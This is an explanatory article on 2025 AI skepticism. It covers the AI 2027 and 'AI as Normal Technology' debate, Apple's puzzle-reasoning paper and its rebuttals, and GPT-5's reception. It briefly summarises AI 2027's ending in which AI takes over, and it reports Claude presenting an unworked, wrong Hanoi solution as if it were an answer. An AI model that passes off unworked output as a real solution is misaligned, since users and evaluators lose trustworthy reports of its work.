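# AI Skepticism on X in 2025: Claims of a Plateau, a Bubble and Long Timelines

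## April 2025: short timelines and the case for AI as a normal technology

AI skeptics in 2025 disputed the view that human-level artificial intelligence was only a few years away. Researchers usually call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when a capability like this will arrive, with "short" meaning a few years and "long" meaning a decade or more. The skeptics made their case in papers, essays and interviews, and much of the debate about these took place on X, formerly Twitter.

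### Two documents and their audience

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group in California, released *AI 2027*, the best-known statement of the short-timeline view. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* is a forecast told as a story. In March 2027 a fictional American company builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply. The company sets many copies to work on AI research, and each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. By the end of the year there is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every kind of mental work. The United States and China race each other throughout. In one ending the AI takes over and humanity dies out, and in the other the company slows down and humanity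 manages to survive.

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). So 2027 was early even for them, and they have revised their dates several times since. The scenario still drew attention. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it, and Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) described Kokotajlo as having leapt into the limelight.

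The best-known alternative appeared on 15 April, when the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. It argued that AI would change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades and with people in control. Kapoor and Narayanan had not written it as a reply, and a symposium at the institute determined its publication date. But commentators soon paired the two documents, and *Understanding AI as a social technology* mentions the columnist Ezra Klein as one who did.

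X mattered to this debate because researchers, company staff, investors and reporters all used it. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both post there, as do longtime critics of the industry such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. A well-known researcher could summarize a finding in two sentences and a rival could answer within the hour, giving a reporter both sides of a story before many people had read the paper. Posts sometimes served as sources themselves. When Kapoor and Narayanan listed the skeptical case for their newsletter's readers in 2024, they cited a post on X for LeCun's view, alongside an article in *Science*. It is harder to say how often a post determined the week's coverage. The traditional press, at least, did much to spread the April essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a companion piece from September,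 Kapoor and Narayanan counted three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* within a month.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who doubted the short-timeline view in 2025 made three different claims. Some said AI had hit a plateau, meaning that its capabilities had stopped improving or were improving much more slowly than before. Some said AI was a bubble, meaning that investors had priced AI companies and data centers above what their earnings would justify. Others said timelines were long, with capable AI a decade or more off. Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

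A plateau in AI progress would not necessarily mean a bubble or long timelines. In the 2000s, chip makers stopped raising processor clock speeds because higher speeds cost too much for too little benefit. Kapoor and Narayanan used this example in 2024 when they wrote about the limits of scaling (improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters). The chip industry did not collapse, and computers kept getting more useful in other ways. AI companies could likewise have two years of little progress, earn their money back on the models they already sell, and then reach AGI by 2030 with a new method.

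The dot-com crash shows that a bubble can occur without a plateau or long timelines. Investors in 2000 had overpaid for internet companies, but the internet kept improving and spreading. Investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that arrives on schedule, for instance because competition pushes prices down to cost.

Steady progress can still take a long time, as it did with self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software, but the process still took over two decades. Similarly, a company may be fifteen years from AGI even if its models improve every year and its customers pay enough to justify its share price.

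The claims are connected in practice. On the technology publisher O'Reilly's site, an admiring discussion of the April essay noted that belief in imminent AGI has shaped investment as well as government policy. Someone who doubts that AGI is imminent therefore has a reason to doubt AI share prices. That reason is not conclusive, and a fall in share prices would not show when AGI will arrive.

### The argument for slow change

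Kapoor and Narayanan fit the claim of long timelines loosely at best. They expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take a long time, but they give no date for AGI.

*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a new species that will decide its own future. It first separates four stages that all get called "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title give the example of a language model, then a code editor built on it, then individuals who make simple apps with AI, and eventually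 extreme personalization. A sudden jump in methods does not carry through immediately to the later stages, because each stage has its own speed limits.

The limits are tightest where mistakes hurt people. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior or what will happen to them, such as criminal risk scores. Most of these used decades-old statistical techniques. Epic, a health-records company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already spotted the sepsis. That information isn't available when the prediction is needed.

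Ordinary office work is less dangerous, but habits and workflows change slowly there too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but for nearly forty years afterward electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a phrase the paper takes from work by the economic historian Paul A. David. Inertia was only part of the reason. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. This required different buildings, more autonomy for workers, and new ways of hiring and training, which each industry had to work out by experiment.

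If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 corresponds to the opening of Edison's station, then December 2026 corresponds to late 1886, and the equivalent of 1920 falls around 2060. That date is not a reliable forecast, because ChatGPT needed no new wiring and its users already owned computers. The comparison supports only the vaguer claim that reorganizing work is the slow part of such a change and has taken decades before.

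Test scores were rising fast. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Kapoor and Narayanan think this shows very little about whether it can practice law. The exam rewards knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at retrieving, while preparing a legal filing takes judgment and has no single right answer to grade it against. Their general complaint is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people think it measures. The tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work. Forecasts have the same problem. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. This is a good argument against inferring usefulness from a benchmark, but it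 does not by itself show that the usefulness is small. To show that, Kapoor and Narayanan relied on trials with working professionals, which by early 2025 had generally found modest gains.

"AI as Normal Technology" is more contentious on superintelligence. It calls the idea, as people usually conceive it, incoherent because it puts mice, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence that nobody can define. The paper argues that AI's effects depend instead on power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same biology as their distant ancestors, but tools and knowledge now let them alter the climate. The paper therefore compares AI with people who use AI, and expects AI to far outperform them in few real-world tasks, with chess a poor guide to the rest. It makes two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting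 geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

If that is right, control looks like an engineering problem. Companies can audit systems before release, monitor them in use, limit their access to what a task requires, and install circuit breakers that halt them when something goes wrong. More and more human jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it did it. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that alignment, or training good behavior into the model, is less dependable. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or phishing, so the main defenses have to be elsewhere, in spam filters, browsers and trained staff. For policy, the paper recommends building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, over trying to keep powerful AI in few hands.

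### What the essay does not claim

Kapoor and Narayanan never say that AI capabilities will stall, but many readers thought they did, and interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan found the surge strange. They explained in their guide that they expect effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak product release nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. They also rejected the label they have been given in this debate, writing, "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics."

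The guide corrected two other misreadings. The first was that "normal" means predictable. AI companions and the harms of flattering chatbots had surprised most observers, and the authors expected more such surprises. The second was that deployment is the same as diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

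### Objections

Scott Alexander replied for the short-timelines camp in the summer of 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thought Kapoor and Narayanan had judged the speed of diffusion by the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He also disagreed that hours of use were the right measure, since a government aide could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

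The guide responds to the point about doctors with a different survey, in which the American Medical Association found that about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Both figures may well be right, since "clinical decisions" is a much wider category. Each side has picked the measure that suits its theory, reach for Alexander and depth of use for Kapoor and Narayanan, and neither number shows how much medicine has changed.

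Alexander's better point is that the *AI 2027* story only needs AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI, not hospitals or law firms. An AI company faces little regulation over how it uses its own models, its staff are expert users, and no one has to redesign a factory. If AI speeds up AI research inside such a company, the slow diffusion of AI everywhere else does not hold that research back.

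He also disputed the proposed limits on how fast AI can learn. Self-driving software took two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The difference is data efficiency, or how much one learns from each example, and he saw no reason why AI should stay worse at this than people. To the objection that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, he replied that size raises the same puzzles. It is unclear whether a very long, very thin snake is bigger than a man, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. He granted that forecasting ability may have a ceiling but asked why it should be exactly at the level of today's best human teams, given how much those teams have improved since the 1980s.

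Kapoor and Narayanan's guide does not attempt a point-by-point rebuttal, because they think the two sides mostly talk past each other, but it does answer two points. Alexander had treated human skill as a product of evolution. They reply that they never meant a biological limit, since better data and tools, including AI, improve human performance too. On self-improving AI, they argue that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks that lie outside the system. This argument works well against a claim about hospitals but less well against a feedback loop inside a laboratory, unless one also believes that a laboratory cannot produce very capable AI without long experience of the outside world. They do believe this, and much of the dispute depends on it. In a note, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself.

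A year later, the Substack writer oliviahelens covered much of the same ground as Alexander with newer evidence in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), and acknowledged the overlap when a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed it out. oliviahelens suggests that the April essay stayed popular because people would like it to be true, which may be so but is no argument against the essay. The more useful objection is that a change can be slow and still be different in kind. Kapoor and Narayanan are open to this objection because they acknowledge that they cannot see past the world of advanced AI they describe, so everything they predict is compatible with a gradual path to something quite abnormal.

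### Common ground, and the record in 2026

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, organized by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in Asterisk. They had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both sides accepted that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and that things will not be normal if someone builds and deploys it within a decade. They thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. They disagreed about the longer term. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

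This agreement makes the economic evidence of 2026 less useful for deciding between the two views. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan welcomed an essay in which the journalist Derek Thompson sided with them on jobs. American GDP growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan added that the sudden, widespread job losses that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of were unlikely. The figures fit slow diffusion and count against anyone who expected mass unemployment by then, but not against *AI 2027*, since both sides had agreed that people would still be doing most of the work in early 2029. Telling the two views apart would require seeing what happens to productivity and employment after AI has automated most AI research.

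One of the joint statement's forecasts about capabilities soon proved wrong. The signatories had written that AI short of strong AGI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Six months later Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's report that a team of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticized the report severely, noting that the "single prompt" behind the project ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they also wrote of "mounting evidence" that agents could do certain kinds of work for very long stretches without getting stuck. Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis about diffusion still stands, since they had always said that it would hold under rapid progress.

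In May 2026 they also made a distinction that many readers of the original essay had missed. Their argument about jobs relies on slow adoption, but their argument about safety cannot, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change its workflows. They expected AI-assisted hacking to pose a real danger to schools, hospitals and power grids. They still recommended resilience, through paid searches for security flaws, AI-assisted testing of public systems, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They thought restricting the models would gain a few months at most, since openly available ones were only that far behind. In July the AI Futures Project instead proposed slowing AI research and delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported.

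## June 2025: Apple's puzzle experiment and the dispute over what it showed

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument was mostly about how fast AI spreads. In early June 2025, six researchers at Apple questioned something more basic, whether the newest models' reasoning carries over to harder problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models logic puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were big enough. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". If so, scaling up the same kind of model would not lead to AGI, which would support claims of long timelines and perhaps of a plateau. The experiment alone could not show a plateau, because it compared models from a single period.

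### The experiment

AI companies usually advertise reasoning models with their scores on mathematics exams, but Shojaee and colleagues did not trust those scores. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 but the models did worse, possibly because their training data contained the 2024 questions. Puzzles are easier to control because a researcher can add one piece at a time without changing the rules, and a program can check every move.

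The team used four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap ends. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given order.

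Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that reason at length before answering with closely related models that do not. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 alongside V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. A single illegal move made an attempt a failure, but a solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

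On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the thinking models at first wrote more reasoning, but they wrote less as they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most of their token allowance was unused. On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the algorithm and a model only had to follow it. Following an algorithm should take less work than devising one, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were weak at executing logical steps as well as at finding solutions.

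### How much small errors explain

Some of the collapse is due to arithmetic, because longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. To move the largest disk in Tower of Hanoi, the player must first move all the others off it, and afterwards move them all back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2^N − 1 moves, and 8 disks need 255. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole solution right with probability p raised to the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, however many disks there are, would then solve 8 disks in about 77% of attempts, 10 disks in 36% and 12 disks in 2%.

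Apple's results do not fit this calculation. With 8 disks, the typical first error comes near move 40 according to one passage of the revised paper and near move 50 according to another. One error in 50 moves is an accuracy of about 98% per move, far too low to explain the success on smaller towers.

| Disks | Moves | Expected success at 99.9% per move | Expected success at 98% per move | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) |
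|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 53% | Near 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 8% | Under 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | Under 1% | Near 0% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

A constant error rate can't explain the last column. Even an 80% success rate at 7 disks would imply about 64% at 8, but Claude got almost none right. The first error also came later with 10 disks, around move 100, than with 8, whereas a constant 2% error rate would put it in about the same place for both. So the models' behavior must have changed as the towers grew, and much of the later argument was about how it changed.

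### "GaryMarcus'd"

The paper spread quickly. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) noted that it came out just before a developer conference at which Apple was expected to say little about AI. On X, the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe wrote that Apple had "just GaryMarcus'd LLM [large language model] reasoning ability". Marcus quoted the post in his Guardian column, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. His first newsletter post about the paper had well over 150,000 readers, the most he had ever had.

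In that post, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus presented the result as new evidence for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize well within the range of examples they learned from but tend to break down outside it. His 1998 paper showed early networks failing in this way on simple arithmetic and sentence prediction. A year later he reported an experiment in which seven-month-old infants could extrapolate where the standard networks of the time could not. He thought Apple had now shown the same weakness in reasoning models, and that the chances of models like Claude or OpenAI's o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He still expected language models to be useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade.

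River Crossing suits this argument better than Tower of Hanoi, because the web is full of Hanoi solutions. Claude could complete the 31 moves of a five-disk tower but not the 11 moves that take three pairs across the river. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that it had seen few River Crossing examples in training. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, disagreed in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025). He pointed out that Wikipedia has the three-pair solution, and that River Crossing requires searching through many options while Hanoi follows a fixed rule. But he also noticed that models did a lot better when the prompt used one of the puzzle's traditional names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of "actors" and "agents". This is better evidence for Marcus's position than most of what Marcus cited, since the problem was the same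 and only the wording was unfamiliar.

Marcus admitted that the argument had a weakness, since many people also fail at 8 disks. He answered that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that AGI should combine that reliability with human adaptability. Chan was happy to let Marcus define AGI this way, but he cared about a different kind of intelligence, the ability to notice when a job needs a program and write one. The programmer Simon Willison, who was less interested in AGI, wrote that reasoning models were already useful to him whether or not they could solve these puzzles (Willison, 2025). Marcus replied that he could still address claims of imminent AGI even if the models had some use.

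### Length, impossible puzzles and code

Critics first objected that the answers were too long for the models to write out. The best-known version of this objection is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. A 12-disk solution then needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within Apple's limit of 64,000, but a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 and does not. He also cited an X user, @scaling01, who had found models writing that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer from getting too long.

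Chan saw something similar when he repeated part of the experiment. With 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed a wrong solution without working it out. This would explain why the models' reasoning got shorter on large towers. It also partly explains why the collapse was steeper than compounding errors would produce, since a model that stops working through the moves will make far more mistakes. Chan called the behavior good judgment, which seems generous because the model still presented a wrong answer in the requested format.

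However, length does not explain the failures at 8 disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus made this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, though he agreed that Apple should have dealt with the token limit for larger towers. In his corrected version, Lawsen also concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can write.

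A simpler objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was correct. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure. This was a serious mistake, but it did not affect the results on smaller puzzles, where the models were already failing at three pairs.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a short Lua program that would print the solution to the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, instead of listing the moves themselves. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for proper statistics. Marcus replied that a student who uses software to solve an integral has not shown that they understand calculus, and Shojaee and colleagues later made the same comparison. Writing a program to solve Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginners,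 so a model that does it may understand the puzzle or may simply remember the code. The result is therefore weak evidence for either side, and a puzzle with no published solution would make a better test.

Marcus also answered several weaker objections in *Seven replies*. Some people had dismissed the paper because its first author was an intern, which he rightly called an ad hominem. Others expected bigger models to do better. He agreed that they might, but complained that nobody could predict the puzzle size at which a given model would fail, so users would have to test everything.

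### The joke and the corrections

Lawsen had meant his comment as a joke. He told readers so after it went viral, and The Decoder quoted him as finding the experience "kind of scary". According to Lawsen's account, relayed by Kellogg (2025) in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, a working researcher told him that so many people had believed it because conference submissions of about this quality were common. The first version contained mathematical errors. For example, the number of tokens per move that it stated did not match the number in its formulas. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus emphasized the hoax and called it pathetic that people were still sharing the comment as a serious rebuttal. The confusion lasted for months. In November, Shin (2025) had to correct *The Illusion of Thinking*, a journal club's write-up with the same title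 as Apple's paper, which had described the comment as genuine work by Anthropic researchers. Although Lawsen was joking, the impossible River Crossing puzzles were a real error, and Apple's team changed their paper because of them.

The revised version leaves out towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness explained the failures. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. With the randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, and its success rate at 8 disks fell from 18% to zero. The team also repeated the supplied-algorithm test on Checker Jumping, and again the algorithm did not help. The main finding still holds, but over a smaller range of puzzles. Reasoning models of early 2025 failed at Hanoi solutions of a few hundred moves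 and at an 11-move river crossing.

Chan thought that even a flawless version of the experiment would not show much about reasoning in general. He placed it in a line of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks that goes back to the 1960s. People who make such claims tend to start from a failure on a toy problem and conclude that success on real problems must be an illusion. Chan wanted critics to support a claimed limit with a proof or a strong empirical trend, explain why it matters for tasks like writing software, and say why researchers will not overcome it. He himself suggested less dramatic limits, namely that training compute cannot keep growing exponentially for very long, that models are sensitive to how a question is worded, and that they make things up.

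In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council then repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results partly supported each side. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies taking turns did even worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. But on river crossings that had a solution, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. Its hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The group ran only ten trials per setting on one model, but their Hanoi result is hard to explain by output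 length alone.

### Planning and execution

In September 2025, Sinha, Arun and colleagues published *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which separated two abilities that Apple's puzzles had combined: planning the steps and carrying out many of them without error. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied words from it and asked for a running total. This requires no planning, yet Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the models in Apple's test had known the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, but had failed to carry it out correctly.

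They also calculated how small gains in accuracy affect the length of task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. On a test of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like a plateau, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long.

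Real models did not have a constant error rate. When Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same problem, but the thinking versions of Qwen3 did not. This effect cannot explain where the first error in a Hanoi solution occurs, since the answer contains no earlier wrong move to influence it, but it matters for agents that work for hours. Thinking models could also do far more steps in one go. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's total exceeds the 2,047 moves needed for an 11-disk tower, but the comparison is loose because a model can add numbers in any order, while each Hanoi move depends on the one before.

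Two months later, a team mostly from the IT company Cognizant solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned only the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

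Voting works here because independent errors rarely coincide. A model that is wrong once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of getting through a million without voting. If each move has only one possible wrong answer, requiring a lead of k votes reduces the error rate to about one in 1,000^k. A two-vote lead means one error per million moves and about a 35% chance of finishing this tower. A three-vote lead raises that chance to about 99.9%.

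This does not refute Apple's paper, because people supplied the strategy, divided up the task and built the voting system. But it makes Apple's result with the supplied algorithm look less damning. Apple's algorithm was recursive. It solves a tower by calling itself on a smaller one, so anyone following it by hand has to keep track of many unfinished calls at once, whereas Cognizant's prompt included everything needed for the next move. Much of the difficulty in Apple's test may have been keeping track of those calls. These puzzle results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how large a tower the models of late 2026 could solve unaided.

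### AI proofs as evidence about reasoning

Marcus ended *Five quick updates* with a post on X by the software engineer Gorgi Kosev, who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The model could not have memorized the answer, because nobody had found it in 80 years. Kosev's description no longer fits, and neither does the strong reading of Apple's paper, that such models only appear to reason.

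The proof is much weaker evidence of reliability, which is what Apple measured. People select successful proofs for publication, so a published proof does not show how often the same model fails on problems of similar difficulty. A model could also be very good at finding an idea that people had missed, as the proof required, and still be poor at doing something easy a thousand times, as a Hanoi solution requires.

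Long AI-written proofs come closer to Apple's test. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A proof of this kind cannot contain an invalid step because a conventional program checks each one and rejects mistakes, much as voting did in the Hanoi system. Marcus could fairly count this in his favor, since he had argued in June 2025 that neural networks need to work together with symbolic programs, and a proof checker is one. The proof is weaker support for his doubts about AGI, because AI companies can give their models a checker.

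## August to November 2025: the reception of GPT-5 and talk of an AI bubble

Marcus's doubts about language models reached a much larger audience in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-4 had been a dramatic improvement on GPT-3, and many people expected GPT-5 to improve as much again, or even to be AGI. It beat OpenAI's earlier models on most tests, but many users didn't see a big improvement. Within two weeks people were arguing about whether AI had stopped improving and whether investors had paid too much for it.

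### The launch

Shortly before GPT-5 launched on 7 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X an image of the Death Star from the Star Wars film *Rogue One*. The post got almost six million views. On the livestream he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject. The same day, Marcus pointed out in *GPT-5 hot take* that the bars in at least two of OpenAI's charts did not match their numbers. In one, the bar for a score of 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%. OpenAI had also left out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did better than GPT-5.

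ChatGPT's users were angrier that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, which many of them preferred. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to get it back, and OpenAI restored it. A new "router", which chose the version of GPT-5 to answer each question, malfunctioned on the first day and made the model look worse than it was. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*). These were mostly failures of marketing and product design, so they are poor evidence about what the model could do.

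### The plateau claim at its strongest

Marcus's *GPT-5*, a post of 9 August, made the more serious case. He called the model "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", meaning Grok 4, and noted that it still broke the rules of chess, misread images and made things up. Dozens of attempts by several companies to build a "GPT-5 level" model had fallen short in the same ways, and he suspected a common cause, the failure to generalize that he had been describing since 1998. He cited a new Arizona State University study as proof that the latest models still had this weakness, although the study used small models trained from scratch and did not test GPT-5.

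Marcus did not say that progress had stopped. By "hitting a wall" he meant real progress on some dimensions and none on others, and his main target was the idea that scaling alone would lead to AGI. He still thought AGI would come, "maybe in the next decade", he wrote a few days later in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*

That month, the computer scientist Cal Newport offered an explanation for the claimed plateau in his *New Yorker* essay *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Newport attributed the leaps made by GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Some time after GPT-4, he wrote, companies found that bigger models and more text were bringing smaller gains, so they turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and thought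 that no amount of tweaking would turn a Camry into a Ferrari.

This argument is stronger than a list of GPT-5's mistakes because it predicts where progress should continue. Post-training works best where a program can check the answer, so models should keep improving at mathematics and coding while lagging at most other work. Newport's evidence on practical value was weaker. He relied partly on Marcus, who told him he wasn't hearing many companies say that 2025's models were much more useful than 2024's.

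### What counts as the previous model

METR had measured GPT-5 before the model's release. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. GPT-5's "time horizon" was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. In January 2026, METR added harder tasks and recalculated some of the figures (METR, 2026).

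| Model | Released | Original estimate (minutes) | Revised estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | not revised |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

On the original figures, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's but only 47% longer than o3's and 27% longer than Grok 4's. The difference from Grok 4 is well within the margin of error. So Marcus was right that GPT-5 barely beat the competition, and so were the people who called it a huge advance on GPT-4.

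The horizon also grew at nearly the same rate in both comparisons. It doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and between o3 and GPT-5 it grew at a rate that would double it in a little under seven. Steady exponential growth looks unimpressive over four months. Few strong models had come out in the almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas people had already used GPT-4o, o1 and o3 before GPT-5. Other tests showed the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o.

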